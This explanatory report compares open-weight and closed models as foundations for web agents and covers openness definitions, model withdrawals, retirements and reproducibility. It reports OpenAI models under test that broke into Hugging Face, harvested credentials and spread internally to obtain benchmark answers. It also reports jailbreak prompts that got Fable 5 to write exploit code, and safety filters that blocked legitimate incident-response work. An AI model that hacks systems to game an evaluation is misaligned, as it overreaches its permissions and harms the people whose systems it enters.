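# Open-weight and closed models as bases for autonomous agents: capability, dependence and reproducibility

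## What an agent takes from its model, and what open and closed mean

An autonomous agent is software that carries out a task over many steps, with a language model choosing each step. Someone gives it a goal, such as booking a trip or fixing a bug in a program, and it works through a browser, a command line or some other tool until the task ends. The model only takes in text, and often images, and produces text. Separate software, called the harness, gives the model its input, carries out the actions it names and enforces limits.

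An agent can be built on a closed or an open-weight model. Closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, run only through their providers' services, and the builder pays to send requests to them. An open-weight model is a file, usually very large, that the builder can download and run. The choice determines who can change or withdraw the model that a working agent depends on.

### One booking, step by step

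Suppose a user asks an agent to find the cheapest direct train from Leeds to Edinburgh on Friday morning and book one seat. The harness opens a ticket site, takes a screenshot and assembles a prompt, which is the material sent to the model on each call. In *MolmoWeb*, Gupta, Wolters and colleagues (2026) describe a typical prompt, which contains the user's instruction, the screenshot, the page's address and title, and the agent's last ten actions.

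The model returns a sentence of reasoning (Gupta and colleagues call it a thought) and one action in a fixed format. The first action might be a click at 31.50 across and 42.25 down, where the window measures 0 to 100 in each direction. The harness converts this into pixels, clicks, and takes a new screenshot, which shows a cursor in the "From" box. On the second call, the model returns an instruction to type "Leeds". The harness types it, and the loop repeats.

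The agent chooses from a short list of actions. Gupta and colleagues use thirteen, including loading an address, scrolling, typing, waiting and sending the user a message. None of them combines two others, so a simple search takes three calls to the model: one to click, one to type and one to press Enter. A form with two stations and a date can easily take a dozen calls before any fare appears.

Once the fares are on screen, the model has to pick the prices out of the image, rule out trains with a change and keep track of the cheapest while the page scrolls. It has no memory between calls beyond what the harness sends back to it. On the payment page, a well-designed harness stops and asks the user to approve the purchase. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reported in July 2026 that users approve agents' requests by default up to 93% of the time, so this step may protect the user less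 than it seems to.

The task ends when the model outputs a closing message or the harness reaches its step limit. Gupta and colleagues allowed 100 steps and counted an unfinished task as a failure. The full record of what the agent saw and did is called its trajectory.

Instead of a screenshot, a harness can send the model the page's accessibility tree, a structured text list of buttons, links and fields that browsers build and screen readers use. Each item is numbered, so the model can answer with the equivalent of "click item 32" and the harness finds where that item is on the page. The model no longer has to read small print in an image or aim a pointer, so the choice of format affects how the work is divided between the model and the harness. Gupta and colleagues warn that one page's tree can run to tens of thousands of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which models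 process text). Trees can also be incomplete or misleading on pages that load their content as they go. Screenshots avoid both problems but need a multimodal model, one that accepts images as well as text.

### How much the harness matters

Cloudflare, which sells tools for building agents, defines the harness in its *Harnesses* documentation as the loop that builds the prompt, loads memory, handles results and decides whether to continue. Osmani (2026), in *Agent Harness Engineering*, also includes sandboxes and recovery paths, and recommends changing the harness after every mistake so that the agent cannot repeat it. A builder can do all of this with either an open-weight or a closed model.

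Mozilla goes further and claims that changing the surrounding software can affect performance more than switching the model. Gupta and colleagues ran two closed models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in the same text-based harness with a limit of 30 steps, then raised Gemini's limit to 100. On WebVoyager, a set of tasks on live websites, the two models finished about 4 points apart, while the longer limit added 11 points to Gemini's score. The longer limit also made more difference than the choice of model on Online-Mind2Web and DeepShop. On WebTailBench, however, GPT-5 scored 29.2% and Gemini 62.1%, and the extra steps added barely one point to Gemini's score. These results roughly support Mozilla's claim, but builders can't always rely on a good harness to make up for a weak model.

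### Weights, endpoints and hosts

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and a large model has billions of them. The weights and the architecture, which specifies the calculations that use them, determine what the model computes from a given input. The output is a set of probabilities, one for each token that might come next. The system uses a sampling rule to pick a token, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again. The weights normally stay the same while an agent works. In the train booking, the fortieth call uses the same weights as the first, but its prompt contains a different screenshot and history.

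Under the definition in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026), the developer of an open-weight model must supply the weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), a full account of the architecture and enough code to compute the model's probabilities for any input. People who have the right to run such a model may still lack the hardware. Simon Willison, a programmer who reviews new models on his blog, found that the files for one of the Kimi models, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came to 595 GB, which is more than an ordinary laptop can hold in memory.

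Many agents never use the model's weights file directly. Their harness sends prompts to an endpoint, a network address that returns text. Convenience explains much of the appeal, as advocates of open models admit. Mozilla's *Owners, not renters* says closed systems lead because hardware, model, hosting, guardrails, monitoring and billing arrive as one package, so a developer can have a prototype working in minutes.

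The package may also include things the caller cannot see. Michaelov and colleagues list system prompts (standing instructions that the provider places before the user's), output filters, hidden reasoning and a sampling rule that providers do not generally state. In effect, an agent on a closed model has two harnesses, the builder's own and one behind the provider's endpoint that the builder cannot edit. Michaelov and colleagues see this as one reason to doubt scientific conclusions that rest on closed models.

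Endpoints serve open-weight models too. A host is a company that runs a model for customers on its own hardware, often one that another company developed. Moving to a host may change little for the harness beyond the address and the price.

Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's weights. A rail company could take a model that handles websites in general and train it on a few thousand recorded bookings from its own site to try to reduce mistakes there. Rewriting the prompt changes what the model receives but leaves the weights alone. With open weights, the company can fine-tune without handing its recordings to a model provider. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source software, includes this among the advantages of open weights in *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026).

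### Who holds which controls

Five arrangements cover most of what builders use. To pin a model means to go on using exactly the same version of it.

| Arrangement | Inspect | Pin | Alter | Copy | Switch off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat product | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Closed endpoint | Provider; the builder sees outputs | Builder, if the provider offers dated versions, and only while it serves them | Provider; the builder only through any fine-tuning service on offer | Provider | Provider |
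| Open weights on another company's host | Anyone can inspect the published weights; only the host sees what it actually runs | Host | Host; the builder if the host accepts custom weights | Anyone, within the licence | Host, for its own service |
| Open weights on the builder's machines | Builder, except for the training data and recipe | Builder | Builder | Anyone, within the licence | Builder |
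| Fully open release on the builder's machines | Builder, including the training data and code | Builder | Builder, up to retraining from the start | Anyone, within the licence | Builder |

In daily use, the third row is much like the second. The host chooses which build of the model to run, on what hardware and for how long. But the builder can leave the host, because the same weights are available to other hosts and to the builder. The fifth row differs from the fourth only in what the developer published, and a host could also serve a fully open model.

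Closed endpoints let users pin a model version only to a limited extent. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o, which OpenAI offered in three dated versions, while the version that the undated name referred to could change. A downloaded copy of an open-weight model is safer, but developers can update or remove the release itself. Michaelov and colleagues therefore advise researchers to record the date and source of the download and to store a copy if they have the space.

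Because of gradations like these, Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI* presents openness as a gradient, with data, code, weights and documentation each open to its own degree. Public argument tends to reduce these distinctions to a single term, often "open source".

### Why open weights are not open source

In ordinary software, open source means that anyone may use, study, modify and share a program, and can get its source code, the text that programmers edit. A model's weights have no such text. They are billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand, and a reader cannot tell from them why the model clicked one button instead of another.

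The Open Source Initiative answered with a separate definition for AI, released in October 2024. It keeps the four freedoms and also requires developers to publish the parameters (the weights and other settings), the complete code for preparing the data and for training and running the system, and "data information". The data information must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It covers where the data came from, how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it, and where others can obtain any data that is public or for sale. A developer who describes only the weights as "open source" must meet the same requirements.

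*The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* does not require full publication of the training data, and some critics think it should. They argue that without all the data, nobody can fully reproduce the system or check it. The Open Source Initiative replies, in the questions and answers that accompany the definition, that the law often lets a developer train on data it may not pass on, such as medical records, and that a stricter rule would confine open source AI to a tiny niche. Developers must share any data they are free to share, and describe the rest in enough detail that a hospital, for example, could assemble a dataset of the same structure from its own patients. This is a fair answer about feasibility, but it gives up exact reproduction, since a description of records cannot replace the records themselves. A fully open model, in the sense of one that comes with its training data, therefore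 meets a stricter standard than the Initiative sets.

Volunteers tested the definition on existing models. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required components or had incompatible legal terms. A few others, including BLOOM and Falcon, would probably have passed under different licences. The Initiative does not treat these results as certification.

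More recent releases, at least the prominent ones, have done no better. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (September 2026 edition) compares sixteen notable open releases and reports that none ships the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's AI definition asks for. However, the ten points Mozilla lists as "the OSI definition", from free redistribution to technology-neutral licensing, come from the Initiative's older standard for software, *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)*, and none of them concerns training data.

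Mozilla's finding still holds despite the mix-up, because a release without data information fails the AI definition whatever its licence. However, a reader who took the ten points as the test could accept a model that fails the AI definition. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) reports that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's earlier edition carry a licence that the Initiative approves, but adds that such a licence does not show that a model meets the AI definition. Other licences only resemble approved ones. For example, the Kimi model that Willison downloaded came under the MIT licence, a short and permissive software licence, with a clause added by Moonshot.

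Some developers do publish a model's weights, data and training code, despite the "none of sixteen" result. Mozilla, in its own introduction, praises a Swiss public consortium for doing so with a national model. The European Open Source AI Index, which rates data, weights, code and documentation separately, lists the Swiss model, Apertus, alongside OLMo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute also developed MolmoWeb, a web agent with open weights, data and training code.

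The weights are enough for the train booking. A builder can run the agent, pin it, fine-tune it and shut it down without seeing the training data. The missing parts matter when someone asks where a behaviour came from. The Open Source Initiative cites a study in which researchers put new information into OLMo's training data and observed how the model memorised or forgot it. They needed the training data and the checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), which a release of only the final weights would not have included.

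### Why early agents ran on closed models

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, could operate a web page, though clumsily, without having been trained to do so. Builders used prompting patterns such as ReAct, in which the model alternates a line of reasoning with an action. Some agents worked from a text version of the page. Others called a site's programming interface, which works well but only on sites that have one.

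Later that year OpenAI gave developers access to the vision version of GPT-4, and by early 2024 research agents such as SeeAct and WebVoyager, the source of the benchmark of that name, were using it on screenshots. Early vision models were poor at specifying an exact point to click. In one workaround, set-of-marks prompting, the harness drew numbered labels over the clickable items so that the model could answer with a number. Builders needed only an account with the provider, not graphics processors or training data.

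The large developers then trained models specifically to operate computers, and OpenAI and Google offered theirs as hosted services. Smaller open-weight models for the same work followed, including UI-TARS, Holo1 and Fara. By that time, researchers were also using closed models to evaluate agents. When Gupta and colleagues tested their fully open agent, they used closed OpenAI models to grade the runs, GPT-4o for WebVoyager and DeepShop and o4-mini for Online-Mind2Web. The score of a fully open agent can therefore depend on a model that its builders cannot keep.

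## How a closed model can be withdrawn, restricted or retired

An agent that runs on a closed model works only as long as its builder has access to that model. Since 2025, builders have lost access, or nearly lost it, in four ways: a government intervened, a provider cut off a customer, a safety filter blocked the work, or the provider retired the model. These differ most in how much time the builder has to react.

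| Cause | Who decides | Notice | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government order | The government, then the provider in choosing how to comply | None in June 2026 | The named models, for every customer |
| Commercial decision | Provider | Whatever the contract provides; 76 days for Cursor | Supply to one company and its users |
| Refusal | Provider, through an automatic filter | None | Single requests; the account still works |
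| Retirement | Provider | Two weeks to a year | One model, for everyone |

A builder who has downloaded a model's weights keeps them through all four kinds of event. How much this helps depends on how often such events happen and how hard it is to switch to another model.

### The order that took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to customers worldwide on 9 June 2026. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners working on cyberdefence. Three days later Anthropic switched both off.

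The cause was an export control directive from the US government, which reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive took effect immediately and barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the two models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. American builders therefore lost access along with foreign ones, although the government had not ordered a general shutdown.

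The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got round Fable 5's safeguards. With these prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic argues that this did not justify a recall. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that result. For someone with a working agent, though, the speed of the order mattered more than whether it was justified.

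Anthropic's other models remained available, so an agent that used Opus 4.8 kept working through the weekend. An agent whose harness called Fable 5 had no model until somebody chose a replacement.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the group at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after it was withdrawn. It returned first on Anthropic's own platforms, and customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had to wait longer.

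The model also behaved differently after it returned. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and can block them. It stops the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but Anthropic concedes that it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. When it blocks something, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8, so an agent built on Fable 5 could switch models from one call to the next. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that within days some users complained of tighter limits on coding and censored answers to basic biology questions. These complaints are anecdotal, but Anthropic's own account of the classifier supports the one about coding.

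The same article describes the June order as the first government intervention to suspend general access to a model, and it may not be the last. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. Anthropic has since promised the government earlier access to new models for testing, which might prevent another sudden recall by allowing disputes to be raised before launch. The company accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants a transparent process set out in law.

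A government can also bar certain customers from using a model that remains available to others. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to supply a model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Defense Department and its partners could then no longer use Anthropic's products, so a defence contractor was no longer allowed to run an agent on Claude. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September.

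### When a provider drops a customer

Windsurf and Cursor are code editors whose agents write and repair programs. Both have offered their users models from other companies, which makes them customers of their own competitors.

In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy the company. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, complained publicly that Anthropic had given less than five days' notice. Anthropic cited "sustainable partner capacity". According to the technology site BestHub, analysts suspected that Anthropic wanted to keep Claude's data away from OpenAI and free up resources for Claude Code, its own coding agent. One long-time user, Ronald Mannak, left for Cursor because he needed Claude 4 and found Windsurf's setup for it too cumbersome. Windsurf had its own coding models, the SWE-1 series, but BestHub judged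 that they lagged behind the leading models in real work.

SpaceX, which had already absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI and its Grok models, completed a $60 billion purchase of the code editor Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November.

OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains why OpenAI cancelled its contract with Cursor. OpenAI could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service, because Musk's companies had broken them before. It cited Twitter, which it accuses of breaking its contract after Musk bought it, and xAI, whose violations Musk had admitted under oath. The contract let OpenAI cancel only for a limited time after Cursor changed hands, so OpenAI would have lost that right if it had waited to see how SpaceX behaved. OpenAI gave the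 longest notice the contract provided for, and said Cursor would not get its next model, Astra.

The research firm IDC (2026) also raised the concern that Cursor's new owner could use OpenAI outputs for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Cursor generates a large stream of these outputs on coding, debugging and tool use. OpenAI did not cite this concern in August.

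The cutoff never happened. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived on 12 November, then announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December. The editor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. The agreement also strengthens the protections on how OpenAI's outputs can be used, which is consistent with IDC's interpretation.

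Developers kept the OpenAI models they already had in Cursor, after three months of not knowing whether they would. If the models had been cut off, anyone with an OpenAI account could have continued at standard prices by entering their own API key, the code that identifies a paying customer. Cursor said OpenAI models accounted for only about 5% of its user traffic. The case is weaker evidence of danger than the August headlines suggested, but it shows that an agent reached through an intermediary depends on a contract its user did not sign and probably cannot read.

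### Why EU switching rules do not help

The European Union's Data Act, *Regulation (EU) 2023/2854* (2023), includes a chapter on switching between cloud services that has applied since 12 September 2025. The law firm Greenberg Traurig explains that it also binds providers outside the EU if they have EU customers.

The chapter deals with lock-in, where a provider makes it slow or expensive for a customer to leave. *Chapter VI*, from the law firm Hannes Snellman, reproduces Article 23, which requires providers to remove commercial, technical and contractual obstacles to moving to a competitor or to the customer's own machines. Under Article 25, a provider may demand at most two months' notice before the move begins and must give the customer at least 30 days to retrieve data.

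The two months are the maximum notice that a customer owes the provider. A company in Windsurf's position needs a minimum for the notice that the provider owes the customer. As Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, the rules protect customers who leave a provider, but not customers whom a provider drops. A provider cannot hold a firm in Berlin for a year if the firm wants to take its agent elsewhere, but the right to switch gives the firm no claim to continued service if the provider wants to drop it.

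The firm also would not take the model with it. The right covers the customer's exportable data and digital assets, but the provider may withhold data about how its service works internally where trade secrets are at risk. A closed model's weights are presumably among the clearest trade secrets an AI company has.

The scope of the rules is also uncertain. Greenberg Traurig describes a grey zone in which providers have to assess whether each service counts as a "data processing service". The law firm DLA Piper (2025) lists exceptions for services with mostly custom-built features and for those supplied only for testing.

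### When the filter says no

Hugging Face runs the site from which many people download open-weight models and datasets. In July 2026 it discovered that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. The agent had entered through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports that OpenAI's models were responsible. They were being tested and had gone looking for the answers to a benchmark called ExploitGym.

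The responders wanted AI agents to read a log of more than 17,000 events, and they first tried hosted models, Claude Opus and Fable. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the analysis required submitting real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests. Anthropic's arrangement for passing blocked Fable requests to Opus seems not to have helped, since requests to Opus failed too.

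Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, on its own infrastructure. Hugging Face reports that the agents finished in hours work that usually takes days. Neither the attacker's data nor the credentials in it left the company. Fortune (2026) noted that this use of a Chinese model attracted more attention than the attack.

Anthropic had explained why it uses such filters two weeks earlier, when it brought Fable 5 back. A request to find security holes may come from a defender or an attacker, so its classifiers block ambiguous requests as well as plainly harmful ones. They also block some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. The margin catches some harmful requests that look innocent. It also makes jailbreaks, the tricks that get past a model's safeguards, less useful, because a minor one tends to unlock only something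 inside the margin. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It expected this to frustrate users, but accepted that so it could offer the model's other abilities to the public.

The argument for the filters is that they prevent misuse, but attack logs are especially hard for them to classify because a log looks the same whether an attacker or a defender sends it. Hugging Face wrote that the incident was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and advised defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before they need it.

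A provider can exempt people it trusts from its restrictions, and Anthropic already does this to some extent with Mythos 5, which exists for vetted defenders. But approval takes time, and a team with an intruder in its systems does not have much. SANS, which trains security professionals, said, "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." This is one incident, at a company with unusual expertise and plenty of hardware, and a small firm might have had neither option.

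A refusal is harder to handle in an agent than in a chat window, where the user can rephrase the question. An agent may get a refusal on its fortieth call, with half the files already changed, and the harness has no good next step unless the builder planned for that.

### Retirement dates

Export orders and corporate feuds rarely cause a closed model to be withdrawn, but providers retire models routinely. Any agent that stays on one closed model for long enough will have that model retired.

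The main providers promise different amounts of warning before they retire a model. OpenAI gives at least six months for generally available models, three months for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for public models and publishes dates before which it will not retire the current ones. It has also committed to preserving the weights of retired models, but this does not give customers continued access to them. Google publishes an "earliest" shutdown date for its established Gemini models and gives at least two weeks for previews.

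These terms come from *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026), the first large study of what developers do when a model becomes unavailable. Kim cites trackers that put a model's life at 6 to 12 months, down from 18 to 24. OpenAI scheduled GPT-4, o4-mini and several other models for shutdown on 23 October 2026. Gupta and colleagues had used o4-mini to grade their web agent, so retirement affects published research as well as products.

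#### How Kim counted

Kim searched GitHub, where programmers store and share code, for commits, which are recorded changes to a program. The searches combined the names of retired models with words such as "deprecated" and "migrate". They found 22,555 commits made between 2024 and September 2026 in 17,703 projects.

To match commits to retirements, Kim compiled 46 entries from the deprecation pages of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and kept a commit if its message named one of those models or services and included a verb such as "replace" or "upgrade". Kim then removed commits that moved to a model that was later retired, for example from Gemini 1.5 Flash to Gemini 2.0 Flash. This cut the candidates by a third, to 5,139 commits, of which 3,933 concerned models that had already been retired.

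Keyword matching is crude, so two graduate researchers read a sample of 300 matched commits without seeing each other's labels. They agreed closely on five of the six things they coded, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.89 and 0.95 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). Only 62% of the commits were genuine migrations. The rest updated a list of models or some documentation, moved in the wrong direction, or had nothing to do with the retirement.

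In the raw data, 72% of commits came after the shutdown date, and the median migration came 39 days after it. But false matches were more common before shutdown than after, which made developers look more punctual than they were. When Kim reweighted the data to allow for this, the share of late migrations rose to 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 84%.

Among the genuine late migrations in the sample, the study's coders classed 40% as repairs to something in production, 45% as planned changes that mentioned no breakage, and 14% as tidying up. These labels do not support the statement in Kim's abstract that the late migrations came after the application had started failing. If the sample is representative, about a third of all genuine migrations were late repairs of a broken application (40% of the 82% that were late), well below the four in five that the abstract implies. The true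 share may be higher, because some developers will have fixed a fault without mentioning it.

Usually the endpoint returned an error and the feature stopped working. In 8% of genuine migrations (14 of 180), the failure was silent because the program caught the error and carried on, showing users an apology, an empty result or demonstration data. One application that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. For an agent, a silent failure is worse than a crash because later steps may build on the false result.

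#### Does more notice help?

Anthropic, with the shortest notice periods, had the highest share of late migrations, at 89%. OpenAI had 66% and Google 64%. To estimate the effect of notice itself, Kim fitted a logistic regression to the OpenAI and Anthropic commits:

ln(odds of a late migration) = a − 1.52 × ln(days of notice)

The odds are the number of late migrations for each one on time, and a is a constant. Doubling the notice adds ln 2, or 0.693, to the logarithm of the days, so the log-odds fall by 1.52 × 0.693 = 1.05. This multiplies the odds of a late migration by e^−1.05, or about 0.35.

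Suppose 90 of every 100 migrations are late, which is odds of 9 to 1. On this estimate, doubling the notice from 60 days to 120 would lower the odds to about 3.1 to 1, so 76 in 100 would still be late. Doubling it again, to 240 days, would lower the odds to roughly 1.1 to 1, or 52 in 100.

The estimate also depends on how Kim treats the data. With the coders' corrections, the coefficient is −1.36, and doubling the notice multiplies the odds by 0.39. When Kim adds Google and assumes that its "earliest" dates count as a year's notice, the coefficient shrinks to −0.95 and the multiplier is 0.52.

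A selection of the retirements, with uncorrected shares, suggests more caution still:

| Retired model or service | Notice in days | Migrations after shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 86% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 62 | 97% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 59% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 | 97% |
| GPT-4o realtime preview | 234 | 71% |
| Assistants API | 365 | 14% |

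With six months' notice, 59% were late in one case and 97% in another. The result for the Assistants API, an OpenAI service for building agents, was very different from all the others. Unusually, leaving it meant rewriting code, and Kim acknowledges that this may have encouraged people to plan.

Kim's reported standard error of 0.09 is also too small, because it accounts for several commits coming from the same project but not for all commits about one retirement sharing the same notice period. There are effectively 13 observations, one per retirement, and across them the correlation is −0.53 (p = 0.06), which is only suggestive. A firm year of notice probably helps, but the data are weak evidence that 120 days is better than 60.

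In early March 2026 Google postponed the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 31 March to 1 June. From February to July, developers made a steady 23 to 29 commits a week to move off the model, with no rush at either date. By contrast, in the first week after three of Anthropic's retirements on about 60 days' notice, developers made 25 times the usual number of fixes. Kim cannot tell from the commits whether Google switched Gemini 2.0 Flash off gradually or whether the projects using it depended on it less.

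#### The work of replacing a model

In 94% of migrations, the developer had to edit source code because the model's name was written directly into the program. The other 6% changed only configuration files or documentation. Kim points out that keeping the name in a setting would have made most of these migrations a one-line change.

Migrating agents took more work than migrating simpler programs. In applications that only send prompts, the median migration changed 2 files and added 6 lines. In applications with tools or agent calls, it changed 5 files and added 63 lines. Fine-tuned applications needed the largest changes, at 14 files and 693 lines, because their extra training did not carry over from the retired model to the new one. Agent developers still migrated late about as often as developers of prompt-only applications, with 72% of their migrations coming after shutdown, compared with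 73%.

Lines of code probably understate the work of switching models. The replacement model may reject settings that the old one accepted, and a prompt tuned to one model can work badly on another. Only 4.5% of the commit messages mention an evaluation or regression suite, a set of tests that would show whether the new model does the task as well as the old one. Other developers may have tested without saying so, but many seem to have just changed the model name and checked that the program ran, a check that a booking agent could pass while still choosing the wrong fare.

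Few developers left the provider that had retired their model. Of the 2,236 migrations whose messages name a destination, 8% went to a different provider, while about 70% stayed with the same one, usually moving to the recommended successor. Another 16% added a second provider alongside the first. Developers whose application had broken were no more likely to leave. Developers also seemed to learn little from earlier retirements. In the 85 projects that went through two or more, 73% of migrations were late both the first time and afterwards, although the later fixes came sooner.

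#### What commits leave out

Kim's commit data covers only projects whose developers named the old model in a commit message, so it misses projects that their owners abandoned when the model became unavailable. GitHub also limits search results, and Kim kept only the first 200 to 300 for each query and period, so the data undercounts the busiest months. A developer who stopped using a model in time but deleted its name later counts as late.

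Much of the code on GitHub is hobby work, and a bank with a team on call may behave quite differently. Kim partly tested for this by comparing projects by popularity. After excluding projects that merely list models, the late share was between 80% and 82% at every level, from projects with no stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark) to those with a hundred or more. That makes it harder to blame the result on neglected side projects, but it is little evidence about private company code.

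### Would a multi-provider layer solve it?

A common reply to these concerns is that builders should never tie an agent to one model. Tools such as LiteLLM and OpenRouter connect the harness to the providers through a single interface, so in principle the builder can swap models by changing a setting.

In Kim's data, only 3% of the migrations happened in code that already had one of these layers, and 70% of those were late, compared with 72% in code without one. Kim concludes that having a layer makes the fix smaller, but the medians do not show this. Projects with a layer changed 4 files and added 20 lines, while projects without one changed 2 files and added 8. Their fixes were smaller only than those of projects that built a layer during the migration, which added 164 lines. Projects with layers may be bigger and more complicated to begin with, so the comparison is not a fair test in either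 direction.

A better defence of layers is that the study could not detect their successes. If a layer switches to a backup model automatically, or the builder changes a setting stored outside the code, no commit names the retired model, so Kim could not count the change. The sample's 115 migrations are only those where somebody still had to edit the code. Kim's keyword rule also missed more than half of the layers that the human coders found. The figures therefore refute the idea that a layer is enough by itself, but they don't show how many outages layers have prevented.

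How useful a layer is also depends on why the model is unavailable. When Fable 5 became unavailable on a Friday evening, an agent with a second model already configured and tested could have been running again in minutes. Windsurf's users could have benefited just as much from a ready alternative, provided it was good enough at their work. But Hugging Face's responders had already tried more than one hosted model without success, so a layer would have helped them only if it included a model they ran themselves.

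Most of the work in preparing a backup model is testing it. Adding a second provider to a settings file takes an afternoon, but to find out whether the agent still does its job on that provider's model, the builder has to rerun the tasks and check the results, and repeat this every time either model changes. An open-weight model on the builder's own machines needs the same testing before it can serve as a backup, but those tests stay valid for as long as the builder keeps the same model file and setup.

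## Why agent results from closed models are hard to repeat

A provider may replace the model behind an endpoint, or add a new filter to it, while the endpoint keeps working. People who rely on an old test result may not notice the change, whereas a request to a retired model at least returns an error. This problem affects builders who tested an agent last month as well as researchers who published its score.

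### What repeating a result can mean

Suppose a researcher reports that a booking agent found the cheapest fare in 62 of 100 tasks, and that it did better when it read pages as accessibility trees than as screenshots. The strictest check is an exact rerun, with the same weights, inputs, settings and computation. A looser check is to run the 100 tasks again and see whether the score is near 62. Someone who cares only about the conclusion could build the agent on another model and see whether accessibility trees still help.

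Users cannot exactly repeat an agent run on a closed model. They have no copy of the weights, and Michaelov and colleagues note that closed models do not offer fully deterministic output even where users can adjust the sampling. Some randomness remains even with fixed weights. A new run can produce a similar score, but only while the provider serves the same system, and users have to trust that it does. Anyone can test the conclusion on another model, but if the results differ, outsiders cannot tell whether the closed model itself, a hidden prompt or a filter caused the difference.

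Agents magnify small changes in a model's behavior because each action determines what the model sees next. If an update altered one action in 50, at random, about 55% of runs of 40 model calls would contain at least one altered action (1 − 0.98^40). Many of the altered actions would be harmless, such as a click a few pixels away on the same link. But once the agent opens a different page, the rest of the run has little in common with the original.

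### What a model name covers

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) separates changes to a model from changes to the system around it, which includes prompts, filters and routing. Users experience both as different behaviour under the same name.

| Component | What the provider can change | What a user of a closed endpoint can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Further training, a different model, or lower numerical precision to save money | Nothing directly; the model name in each response is the provider's own statement |
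| System prompt | Its wording | Very little; Anthropic is one of the few providers that publish any of theirs |
| Filters | What they block, and what happens to a blocked request | Refusals, but not the rules behind them |
| Routing | Which variant or server handles a request | Nothing; none of the providers in *Silent Updates* discloses it in responses |
| Decoding settings | The sampling rule and its defaults | The user can set some of them, such as temperature, but cannot confirm the rest |

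Fable 5 came back in July under the same name but with a stricter classifier, which is a change outside the weights. Anthropic announced this change.

Providers deliberately change which model some names refer to. DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases over nineteen months, and Google's automatically updated Gemini names always point to the latest stable model. A dated name such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 is meant to keep referring to the same model. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) therefore treats replacing one model with another as a separate problem from drift within a single dated name, where the provider believes it is still serving the same model.

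### Early evidence of change

Research on this problem usually starts from Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), who compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Michaelov and colleagues report that performance on a test of recognising prime numbers differed by up to 60% between versions. OpenAI had labelled these as different versions, so the study showed how much a product could change in three months, not whether a model could change under the same version name. Nobody can now rerun the GPT-3.5 half of the study, because OpenAI has withdrawn both versions.

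Chen, Zaharia and Zou also asked the same version of a model the same questions twice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that the answers disagreed at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. To show that a model has changed, a study has to find a difference larger than this kind of background variation.

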